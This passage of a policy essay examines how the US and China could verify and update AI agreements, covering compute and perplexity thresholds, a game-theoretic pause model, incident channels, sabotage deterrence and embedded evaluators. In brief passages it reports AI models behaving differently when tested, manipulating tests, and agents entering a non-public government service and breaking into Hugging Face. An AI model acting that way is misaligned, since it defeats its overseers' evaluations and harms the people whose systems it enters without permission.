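Countries could instead limit what a model can do, however its developer built it. They would then have to test each other's models. MIRI points out that a developer might submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Secure hardware could show that the tested model is the one in use, but current chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government.

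The tests are a greater weakness. They can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt or a little extra training might reveal an ability the test missed. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, and may behave differently when tested. Scher would therefore treat an unexplained rise in test scores as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation. A developer can also avoid this check entirely by keeping a model secret.

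A trained model is a computer file containing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in a single byte, would fit on a pocket-sized drive, so copies are much harder to count than missiles or centrifuges. MIRI thinks inspectors might be able to monitor every copy if developers kept the weights secure in a few data centres. Scher doubts that AI companies could protect the weights against a well-resourced state. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

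Governments could try to make chips run only approved models. Scher compares this with the software locks that film and music companies use against piracy, which have a poor record. The restriction would also have no effect on chips without it, so controls on models still depend on knowing where the chips are.

### How confident should countries be?

Harack and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They rated six example agreements by whether countries could verify them today and whether they could after five years of serious effort.

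| Example of an agreement | Today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computations in data centres | No | Yes |
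| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most agreements that countries could verify today involve cooperation rather than limits on what anyone may build. Limits on weapons remain difficult to verify because weapons move around and armed forces want to keep their software secret. The rating for data centres improves most, assuming that countries install special monitoring hardware and build the jointly verified data centre for checking declarations.

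Harack and colleagues based these ratings on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that AI methods would improve quickly and that developers could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Under the second assumption, monitoring would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right about detection, small undeclared sites are also the ones that other countries are least likely to find, and hardware installed elsewhere will not reveal them. The optimistic rating is therefore more convincing for known data centres than for a country's AI activity as a whole.

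Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden capacity determines whether verification succeeds. They still recommend work on all three tasks, partly because progress on the other two may be easier. Their confidence in those two calls for some caution, because they assume that governments carry out the controls properly and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

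Daley doubts that technical progress can solve the political problem, because verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Under the agreement he imagines, the United States and China would have to declare large training runs but could still carry them out. Both might want this if each feared being surprised by the other. But a country that expected its lead in AI to bring a lasting and decisive advantage would have little reason to give its rival any warning.

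Harack and colleagues answer this kind of doubt with the INF Treaty, arguing that new ways of verifying missiles made more agreements politically possible near the end of the Cold War. The example supports them only in part, because the US and Soviet governments had also changed their minds about inspections. Better verification tools may help governments that already want an agreement, and the lack of such tools may stop those governments from reaching one. But the tools are unlikely to persuade a government that believes it can win the AI race.

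## How long can an agreement last when the technology keeps changing?

An arms control agreement has to limit something that inspectors can count, which is rarely the danger itself. The first US-Soviet agreement on long-range missiles, signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers. Both countries then fitted missiles with several warheads each, adding thousands of warheads without exceeding the launcher limits. Later treaties had to count warheads as well. AI is changing much faster than missiles did, so a limit on it could go out of date within a few years or even months.

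### When a compute threshold stops measuring the danger

Compute thresholds are useful because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Better training methods weaken this link. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute as the year before to produce a model of the same ability. After three years, a training run of 10²⁵ operations could produce a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations at the start.

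To keep that ability out of reach, the parties would have to divide their limit by 27. If a developer once needed 10,000 H100 chips running for a month to break the limit, it would now need only about 370. Other countries cannot reliably find such a small cluster with today's methods, so updating the rule could make it impossible to verify.

Some proposed thresholds are already too high to cover leading models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that number as its reporting threshold. Two of the four treaty limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compared are ten times higher, so they would not have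 stopped any of these models.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned of a related problem. New laws assumed that AI improves mainly through larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But companies were already turning to models that reason for longer before they answer, and Caputo cited evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". Pretraining has sped up since then, but the warning about the laws' thresholds has held up well.

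Trained models are also getting cheaper to run, though how fast depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. These estimates cover the cost of running models, so they matter more for an agreement that tries to limit AI use by limiting chips. They don't show how quickly a limit on training goes out of date.

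A chip count can also understate how much AI work the chips can do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 77 per cent more of this work than a year earlier. An agreement that capped raw computing power would not have covered that improvement.

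### OpenAI's alternative yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The usual form is

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

where *N* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this quantity pretraining loss. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero.

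OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be.

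Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute as a measure because the perplexity score improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, even if the amount of compute stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who prefers perplexity for this reason.

But companies' scores are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 900 before dividing by the number of tokens, *N*. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their models score 0.90 and 0.75. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI employees replied that the scores are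 easy to adjust, which is true if everyone agrees on the adjustment. American analysts also adjusted their estimates of Soviet nuclear tests for differences in rock, but for years adjusted them too little.

A more serious problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect anything developers do after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of that 22-point gain, which is more than a year's improvement at the recent pace of progress, came from reinforcement learning.

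In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. The slowdown could be smaller, since companies that could not improve pretraining would probably put more effort into other methods. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

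Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published Anthropic's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss "an excellent research tool" but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. He also noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's reply, a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and companies could use the time to find better training methods. Kaplan still offered to work on shared measures.

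Companies could also game the perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to words containing that letter. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think auditors would notice something this crude but might struggle with subtler cases. For example, a company might switch, for good reasons, to training its models to do something other than predict the next token.

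Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while the limit held, companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit ended or somebody broke it. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a flawed standard would slow development somewhat and companies could amend it later.

Pachocki addressed companies, not governments. Perplexity follows capability more closely than compute does, but in a treaty it would have another disadvantage because rivals would find it harder to check. Countries can look for chips and data centres from outside, but they can measure perplexity only if a model's developer gives them access to the model.

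### Why a pause may become harder to keep

Even with a perfect measure of capability, an agreement could weaken over time. Gan models two countries that agree not to make their AI more capable for 36 months. The follower is six months behind the leader, and both continue to acquire chips and do safety research.

A follower that secretly broke the pause would advance through its own research and by adopting the leader's methods. At first, the leader's methods account for 81 per cent of its progress. The gains from them shrink as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that is standing still. But compute doubles every six months during the pause. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later therefore catches up sooner, even though the capability gap is the same.

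Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats receives 3.2 if the other country does not respond in time. If the other country detects the violation in time, it restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. Compared with complying, a country therefore gains 0.7 (*G*) if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 (*L*) if it fails. Cheating is deterred when the probability of detection, *p*, exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is about 32 per cent here.

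Detection has to come before the follower catches up. If monitors would find a violation at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they find it within *w* months is

1 − e^(−*mw*)

This reaches 32 per cent when *mw* is about 0.383, so halving the response window doubles the monitoring needed. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. They will therefore accept monitoring of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month, which is enough only if the response window lasts at least 6.9 months.

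| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months. Monitors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

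Changing the inputs moves this date a great deal.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
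| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Shared safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. Gan assumes the research cuts the chance of a catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent. With cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying at 31.8 months because so little of the pause would remain that the planned restart would come before a cheat could catch up. The figure is therefore not an estimate of when cooperation fails.

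### How much depends on Gan's assumptions

These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The growth of compute is also an assumption. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The leader could cheat too, and Gan assumes that 12 months are available to detect this. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation can be sustained for only 12.4 months.

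The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In one simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes a leader that waits out the full pause, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, in month 39.6. A breakout in this example is a serious threat only if the follower can do something important with its temporary lead.

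The threat to restart the race must also be believable. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, racing is much more dangerous than the payoffs imply, and Gan calculates an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather let the follower advance than join such a race, so its threat does not deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1 until month 10.4.

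Gan leaves out false alarms, and counts the resources monitoring uses but not what it reveals to a rival. Both problems would make an agreement harder to sustain. But an agreement could last longer if it restricted the production of chips as well as their use, since the response window in the model shrinks only because compute keeps growing. The dates are therefore less persuasive than the general argument that countries which keep building computing capacity during a pause should expect to need faster detection later than they did at the start.

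### Review dates and expiry clauses

Many treaties schedule regular reviews. Members of the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention normally hold a review conference every five years. Members can discuss new technology at these conferences, but they decide by consensus and often finish without a decision. Five years is also a long time in AI. If the cost of running a model of a given ability fell 10-fold a year, it would fall 100,000-fold between reviews.

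An agreement with an expiry date ends unless its members renew it, so they must decide whether to keep an outdated one. An expiry date can also make countries more willing to join, because a bad rule won't bind them forever. The NPT initially ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members made it permanent. New START allowed a single extension of up to five years. The United States and Russia agreed to one in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have ended. When the extension ran out in 2026, they had no agreement to replace the treaty.

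Doubt about renewal weakens deterrence even before the agreement ends. In the repeated game, a 20 per cent chance each year that the agreement will lapse raises the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 11 to 39 per cent, just as an equal chance of a leader losing power does. A fixed end date weakens deterrence further, because a country that cheats just before it has no future cooperation to lose. Gan notes that repeated renewal could make cooperation easier by extending the period over which countries benefit from it, but this works only if both sides expect renewal to succeed.

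Frequent renegotiation causes other problems. A country can demand concessions on unrelated disputes each time an agreement comes up for renewal, or build up its capacity beforehand to strengthen its position. Companies that plan data centres years ahead also need to know roughly what the rules will be.

### Adding Novichoks to the chemical weapons list

Countries can update a treaty without reopening it if they put its technical details in a list that is easier to change. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and how closely inspectors check it. An ordinary amendment needs a special conference at which no member votes against it, followed by ratification. A technical change to the schedules can take effect without ratification. If a member objects to the change, the members decide at their regular conference.

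The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added chemicals to its schedules after an attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls. Russia proposed its own list. On 27 November 2019 the members adopted both proposals by consensus, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

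This was quick for a treaty with 193 members, and it succeeded despite a bitter dispute between Russia and the West. But it took 20 months from the first proposal and came long after the agents were invented. A Russian chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed the Novichok programme in 1992 and later published chemical structures. Governments were reluctant to discuss the agents openly, partly because they did not want to help others make them.

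The list was incomplete again almost immediately. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones, but the OPCW found that it was not on the schedules.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical made or used for a forbidden purpose, even if it isn't on the convention's schedules. An outdated schedule therefore leaves a gap in declarations and routine inspections, but not in the ban. An AI agreement could similarly combine a broad, lasting ban on the most dangerous development with a compute threshold that determines which projects inspectors check. The ban would be harder to apply to AI, because countries agree on what a poison is but not on which AI research is too dangerous.

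### Who should be able to change a threshold?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The parties could change both limits after the agreement took effect, because better methods would make models trained below them more capable. The treaty would also restrict research into such methods, which would slow these gains. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification, under an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China.

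Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easiest to adapt when few parties have to approve changes. In the Wassenaar export-control group, by contrast, any member can block an update. But even if only Washington and Beijing had to approve changes, they could disagree, and other countries may not want to join an agreement whose limits those two can rewrite without them. As a compromise, the ozone treaty lets a large majority tighten existing limits for everyone.

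A technical body would also need to know when a threshold had gone out of date. A company that discovers a much more efficient way to train AI may be the only one that knows, and it has a commercial reason to keep quiet. The public learned how little compute recent Claude models had needed because McCandlish chose to disclose it on social media. Regular confidential reports on training efficiency would give the body earlier warning, but inspectors would have to check them.

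Countries could reduce the need for negotiation by agreeing in advance on how a threshold will change. It might fall by half each year unless the parties voted to keep it, as the snapback procedure restored sanctions on Iran unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Companies could plan for this schedule, and no single country could preserve an outdated threshold by blocking a decision. The schedule would still rest on a guess about future progress. If the threshold fell too slowly, it would permit dangerous models, and if it fell too quickly, it would forbid harmless ones and soon cover clusters too small for anyone to find.

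## What limited arrangements on AI exist or have been proposed?

The United States and China have no agreement that limits the AI either may build. They have a few statements by their leaders, a dialogue between officials, and a plan for a channel to warn each other of accidents. Lonergan (2026) observes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control because they have no means of verification or enforcement. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps that made rivals less likely to misread each other.

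### From Lima to Shenzhen

The two governments have described their meetings differently.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What could be checked, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same commitment | Almost nothing, except through espionage |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No immediate confirmation of a dialogue | A government dialogue on AI | Whether officials meet, by anyone |
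| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" | Whether warnings arrive, by the two governments; some unreported incidents, by their victims |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | A call by Xi to keep AI under human control | Almost nothing |

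On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify the other's compliance, because governments closely guard their launch procedures and software can change after an inspector leaves. But neither has much reason to break the commitment, since few leaders would want a computer to start a nuclear war without them. The Seabed Treaty was similar in that hardly any country was tempted to violate it. The statement doesn't address how AI might influence the person making the decision. If an AI system wrongly warned a president of incoming missiles and recommended a response within ten minutes, the statement would still be satisfied as long as the president made the decision.

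Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, noted that China announced the agreement before the White House confirmed it. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September within the two countries' trade talks, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

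Xi then visited Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, in which the two sides agree to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and to set up the incident channel. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text refers only to AI. The difference could matter in practice because an American official might not consider a runaway military drone a "super intelligence" incident, though it is plainly an AI incident.

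The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a wider agenda in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that China's public summary did not mention this. Neither government had explained who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after a warning.

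The accounts differed most after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI risks, but does not mention agreed guardrails. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed global rules that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

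Bessent added the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers once to "any military decisions" and once to launching a "major military operation". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the broader rule but probably not the narrower one. Voice of America found no written statement from the summit that included the commitment, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work. Even the victim of an attack could seldom tell whether a person had approved it, because the evidence would be in the attacker's computers.

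### Warning each other about accidents

An incident channel is most useful when one side might mistake an accident for an attack. A 2024 Lawfare article gives the example of an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* adds the examples of criminals stealing a powerful model and a hijacked AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries.

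The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline and a military telephone link. The proposed dedicated channel would add technical experts, agreed procedures, and equipment that works quickly and keeps working in a crisis. It would still depend on both sides answering, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

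The recipient also has to believe the message. Suppose an AI system attacks a country's computers, and its government thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. It expects the other government to report 90 per cent of real accidents and to falsely describe 30 per cent of deliberate attacks as accidents. A message reporting an accident would raise the probability of an accident from 50 to 75 per cent, while silence would lower it to 12.5 per cent.

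A government may fail to report an AI accident because it does not know about it, and that silence could be dangerous. OpenAI said that in June 2026 one of its models entered parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public. Australia's government did not learn of this until September, according to the magazine Information Age. Officials can warn another country quickly only if companies detect their own accidents and report them to their home government.

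The two governments also need to agree on what to report. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they lack shared criteria for deciding this. If the threshold is too low, important warnings will get lost among trivial ones, but if it is too high, each government can excuse its silence by saying that an incident was not serious enough.

### Working on safety in parallel

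Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that the United States and China can negotiate binding limits on AI now. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own AI out of self-interest, whatever the other does. They would also exchange some methods, such as ways to test whether a model can design a dangerous germ or evade its operator's control.

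Sharing technical details of AI tests might help a rival build the abilities the tests are meant to find. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to compare a technique's effects on safety and capability. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary. Where sharing technical details is too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

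Sheehan argues that experts can often tell from a detailed conversation whether their counterparts understand a risk and have worked on it, so neither side would have to believe the other's promises. This is weaker than verification, since a government may understand a danger and accept it to win a race. But the conversation might correct an exaggerated fear, as a tour of American sites did for the Soviet biological weapons official Ken Alibek.

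The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that both countries publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. The think tank sees some benefit to the United States even if China does not reciprocate, because Chinese developers could use the American research to make their own models safer. The proposal therefore needs no verification, but it cannot slow a race, and it works only for research that makes models safer without making them much more capable.

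### Notice before training, and agreed warning signs

Mark Daley imagines an agreement that would require countries to declare large AI training runs in advance but would not forbid them. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement for missile tests, each promising at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including the launch area and the expected impact area. Satellites could detect a launch, so an unannounced test would have been conspicuous, but they cannot detect the start of a training run.

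A rule that requires only notice of training runs needs less detection than a cap, because a country gains less by breaking it. Suppose a country that is caught would lose 5. If a secret run above a cap were worth 5 to it, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter it. If the run were legal and secrecy added only the advantage of surprise, worth 1, a chance of about 17 per cent would be enough.

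Advance notice of a large training run could give a rival government useful time. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about a month on 100,000 H100 chips, so notice given 30 days before the start would come roughly two months before the model was ready. The rival could use that time to ask about safeguards or prepare its defences. It could also start a bigger run of its own, so advance notice might speed up the race.

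Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would instead have countries agree on when to slow down. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, lists possible warning signs:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without human help
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
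- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

If these signs showed that dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards, each country would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than a permanent speed limit because neither government wants to lose control of its AI, even if they agree on little else. She does not expect perfect verification, but wants cheating to be detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying makes strategic sense.

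However, most of the evidence would be inside AI companies. Other countries might notice a large new data centre, but they could not see how much research an AI system was doing or how it behaved in a test. The country that would have to slow down would usually be the first to know, and it could delay telling the others. Some of what Wagman lists may also be happening already. The Center for American Progress notes that one leading developer says its models are already helping to develop their successors. The parties would therefore need to set numerical limits and decide who measures them.

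Governments might also disagree about which dangers count. Before the September talks, a post by China's state broadcaster called for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition and widening it later. That would make agreement easier, but borderline cases would probably be the hardest to define, such as a model that is good at finding software flaws and is therefore useful to both defenders and attackers.

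### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a system of deterrence that requires no agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state will act against a rival that is building AI that could dominate it. The state could steal information about the project, corrupt its training runs, launch cyberattacks on its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. If every major power expects this response, none has much to gain by rushing ahead. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

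The threat does not depend on inspectors or a Security Council vote. It also needs less certainty than an accusation under a treaty, since a spy agency can act on evidence that would not persuade other countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend making the threat more stable by clarifying the escalation steps, placing data centres far from cities, and making projects more transparent so that rivals do not attack by mistake.

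Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses how hard it is to know when to act. A state might miss a breakthrough that needed little extra computing power, or attack a harmless project that looked threatening. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), also questions whether sabotage would do lasting damage, since a cyberattack may only delay an AI project, while a nuclear attack can destroy a country.

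Suppose a project needs 12 months of progress and a rival can attack it every six months, undoing three months of work each time. The project would still finish in 18 months. To stop it, the rival would have to attack more often or more destructively, which would increase the risk of war. Supporters of this strategy can reply that even an uncertain threat makes racing less attractive, and that a six-month delay may be valuable if governments use it to negotiate or improve safety.

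Relying on the threat of sabotage may also make it difficult to get the transparency that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want. Since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran has treated inspection as a way to find targets. A government that expected its data centres to be sabotaged would have the same reason to hide them, which would make both deterrence and any later agreement harder.

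### Outside evaluators inside American companies

Some pressure for restraint now comes from AI developers. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not specify how pacing would work. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, according to the Center for American Progress. Anthropic wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism". OpenAI's chief scientist also favoured coordinated slowdowns and later proposed perplexity as a common metric.

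Wagman acknowledges that it is reasonable to ask whether companies leading a race want to slow it for their own benefit. She found this suspicion harder to sustain after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in and found that about 700 agents had taken part, which suggests that outsiders can learn a good deal when a company gives them access.

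Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

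Companies need some power to redact these reports, which might otherwise reveal trade secrets or explain how to misuse a model. This power resembles managed access in an arms inspection. But readers cannot judge whether a redaction was justified without seeing what was removed. A company could reduce this problem by letting the evaluators state how much it had removed and whether they agreed. The scope of the evaluation matters as much as the redactions, since an evaluator who may examine only finished models will not notice a dangerous experiment during training. These evaluators also work by agreement with the companies, whereas a bank cannot refuse examination by the government.

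Foreign governments also gain something from outside audits of AI companies. In its post, the Chinese broadcaster demanded that the United States first show that its rules bind its own companies, including through such audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States already meets much of this demand, partly because Illinois will require audits of leading developers from 2028. China has its own system of compulsory registration and testing. But there is little reason for Chinese officials to trust an American nonprofit's redacted report, or for American officials to trust a Chinese regulator. Wagman therefore sees embedded evaluators as a solution within companies, not between rival states.

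### Stepping stones or substitutes?

The best precedent for starting small comes from Cold War Europe. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 countries agreed to give 21 days' notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting foreign observers was voluntary. In Stockholm in 1986, the same countries extended the notice to 42 days, covered smaller exercises, and accepted inspections that the host had no right to refuse. In the 1987 INF Treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to much more intrusive inspections.

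Supporters of the AI dialogue hope for a similar progression. Officials who meet regularly learn whom to call and what the other side means by its terms. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Sheehan treats a binding agreement as a possible bonus and thinks that unrealistic goals at the start could do harm. He also admits that parallel work may not be enough.

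The opposing argument is that small steps relieve the pressure for larger ones. After the 1963 treaty moved nuclear tests underground, the public had less fallout to fear, and a complete ban took another 33 years to negotiate. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention introduced voluntary reports in 1986, but the convention still has no inspectors. The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking averted American sanctions but did not last. In a Carnegie commentary on the September summit, Jeffrey Prescott accused the two governments and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action". Leaders can cite a dialogue as evidence that they are dealing with a danger, and companies can cite their evaluators.

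A small step replaces a larger one only if governments would otherwise have taken the larger one, and none of these cases shows that a stronger agreement was available at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections in 1963, and Bessent rejected a pause in September 2026, saying "the Chinese won't pause".

The European measures had two advantages over the biological weapons reports: observers and satellites could check whether a notice was accurate, and the countries kept meeting to strengthen the rules. Nobody had the job of checking the biological reports. The AI channel currently has more in common with those reports. Governments could improve it without opening any data centres to inspection by publishing a definition of a serious incident, testing the channel with exercises, and comparing each warning with information from other sources.

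Even the successful European process took 11 years to get from voluntary notices to compulsory inspections. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, and could agree by then on which AI incidents each side must report.
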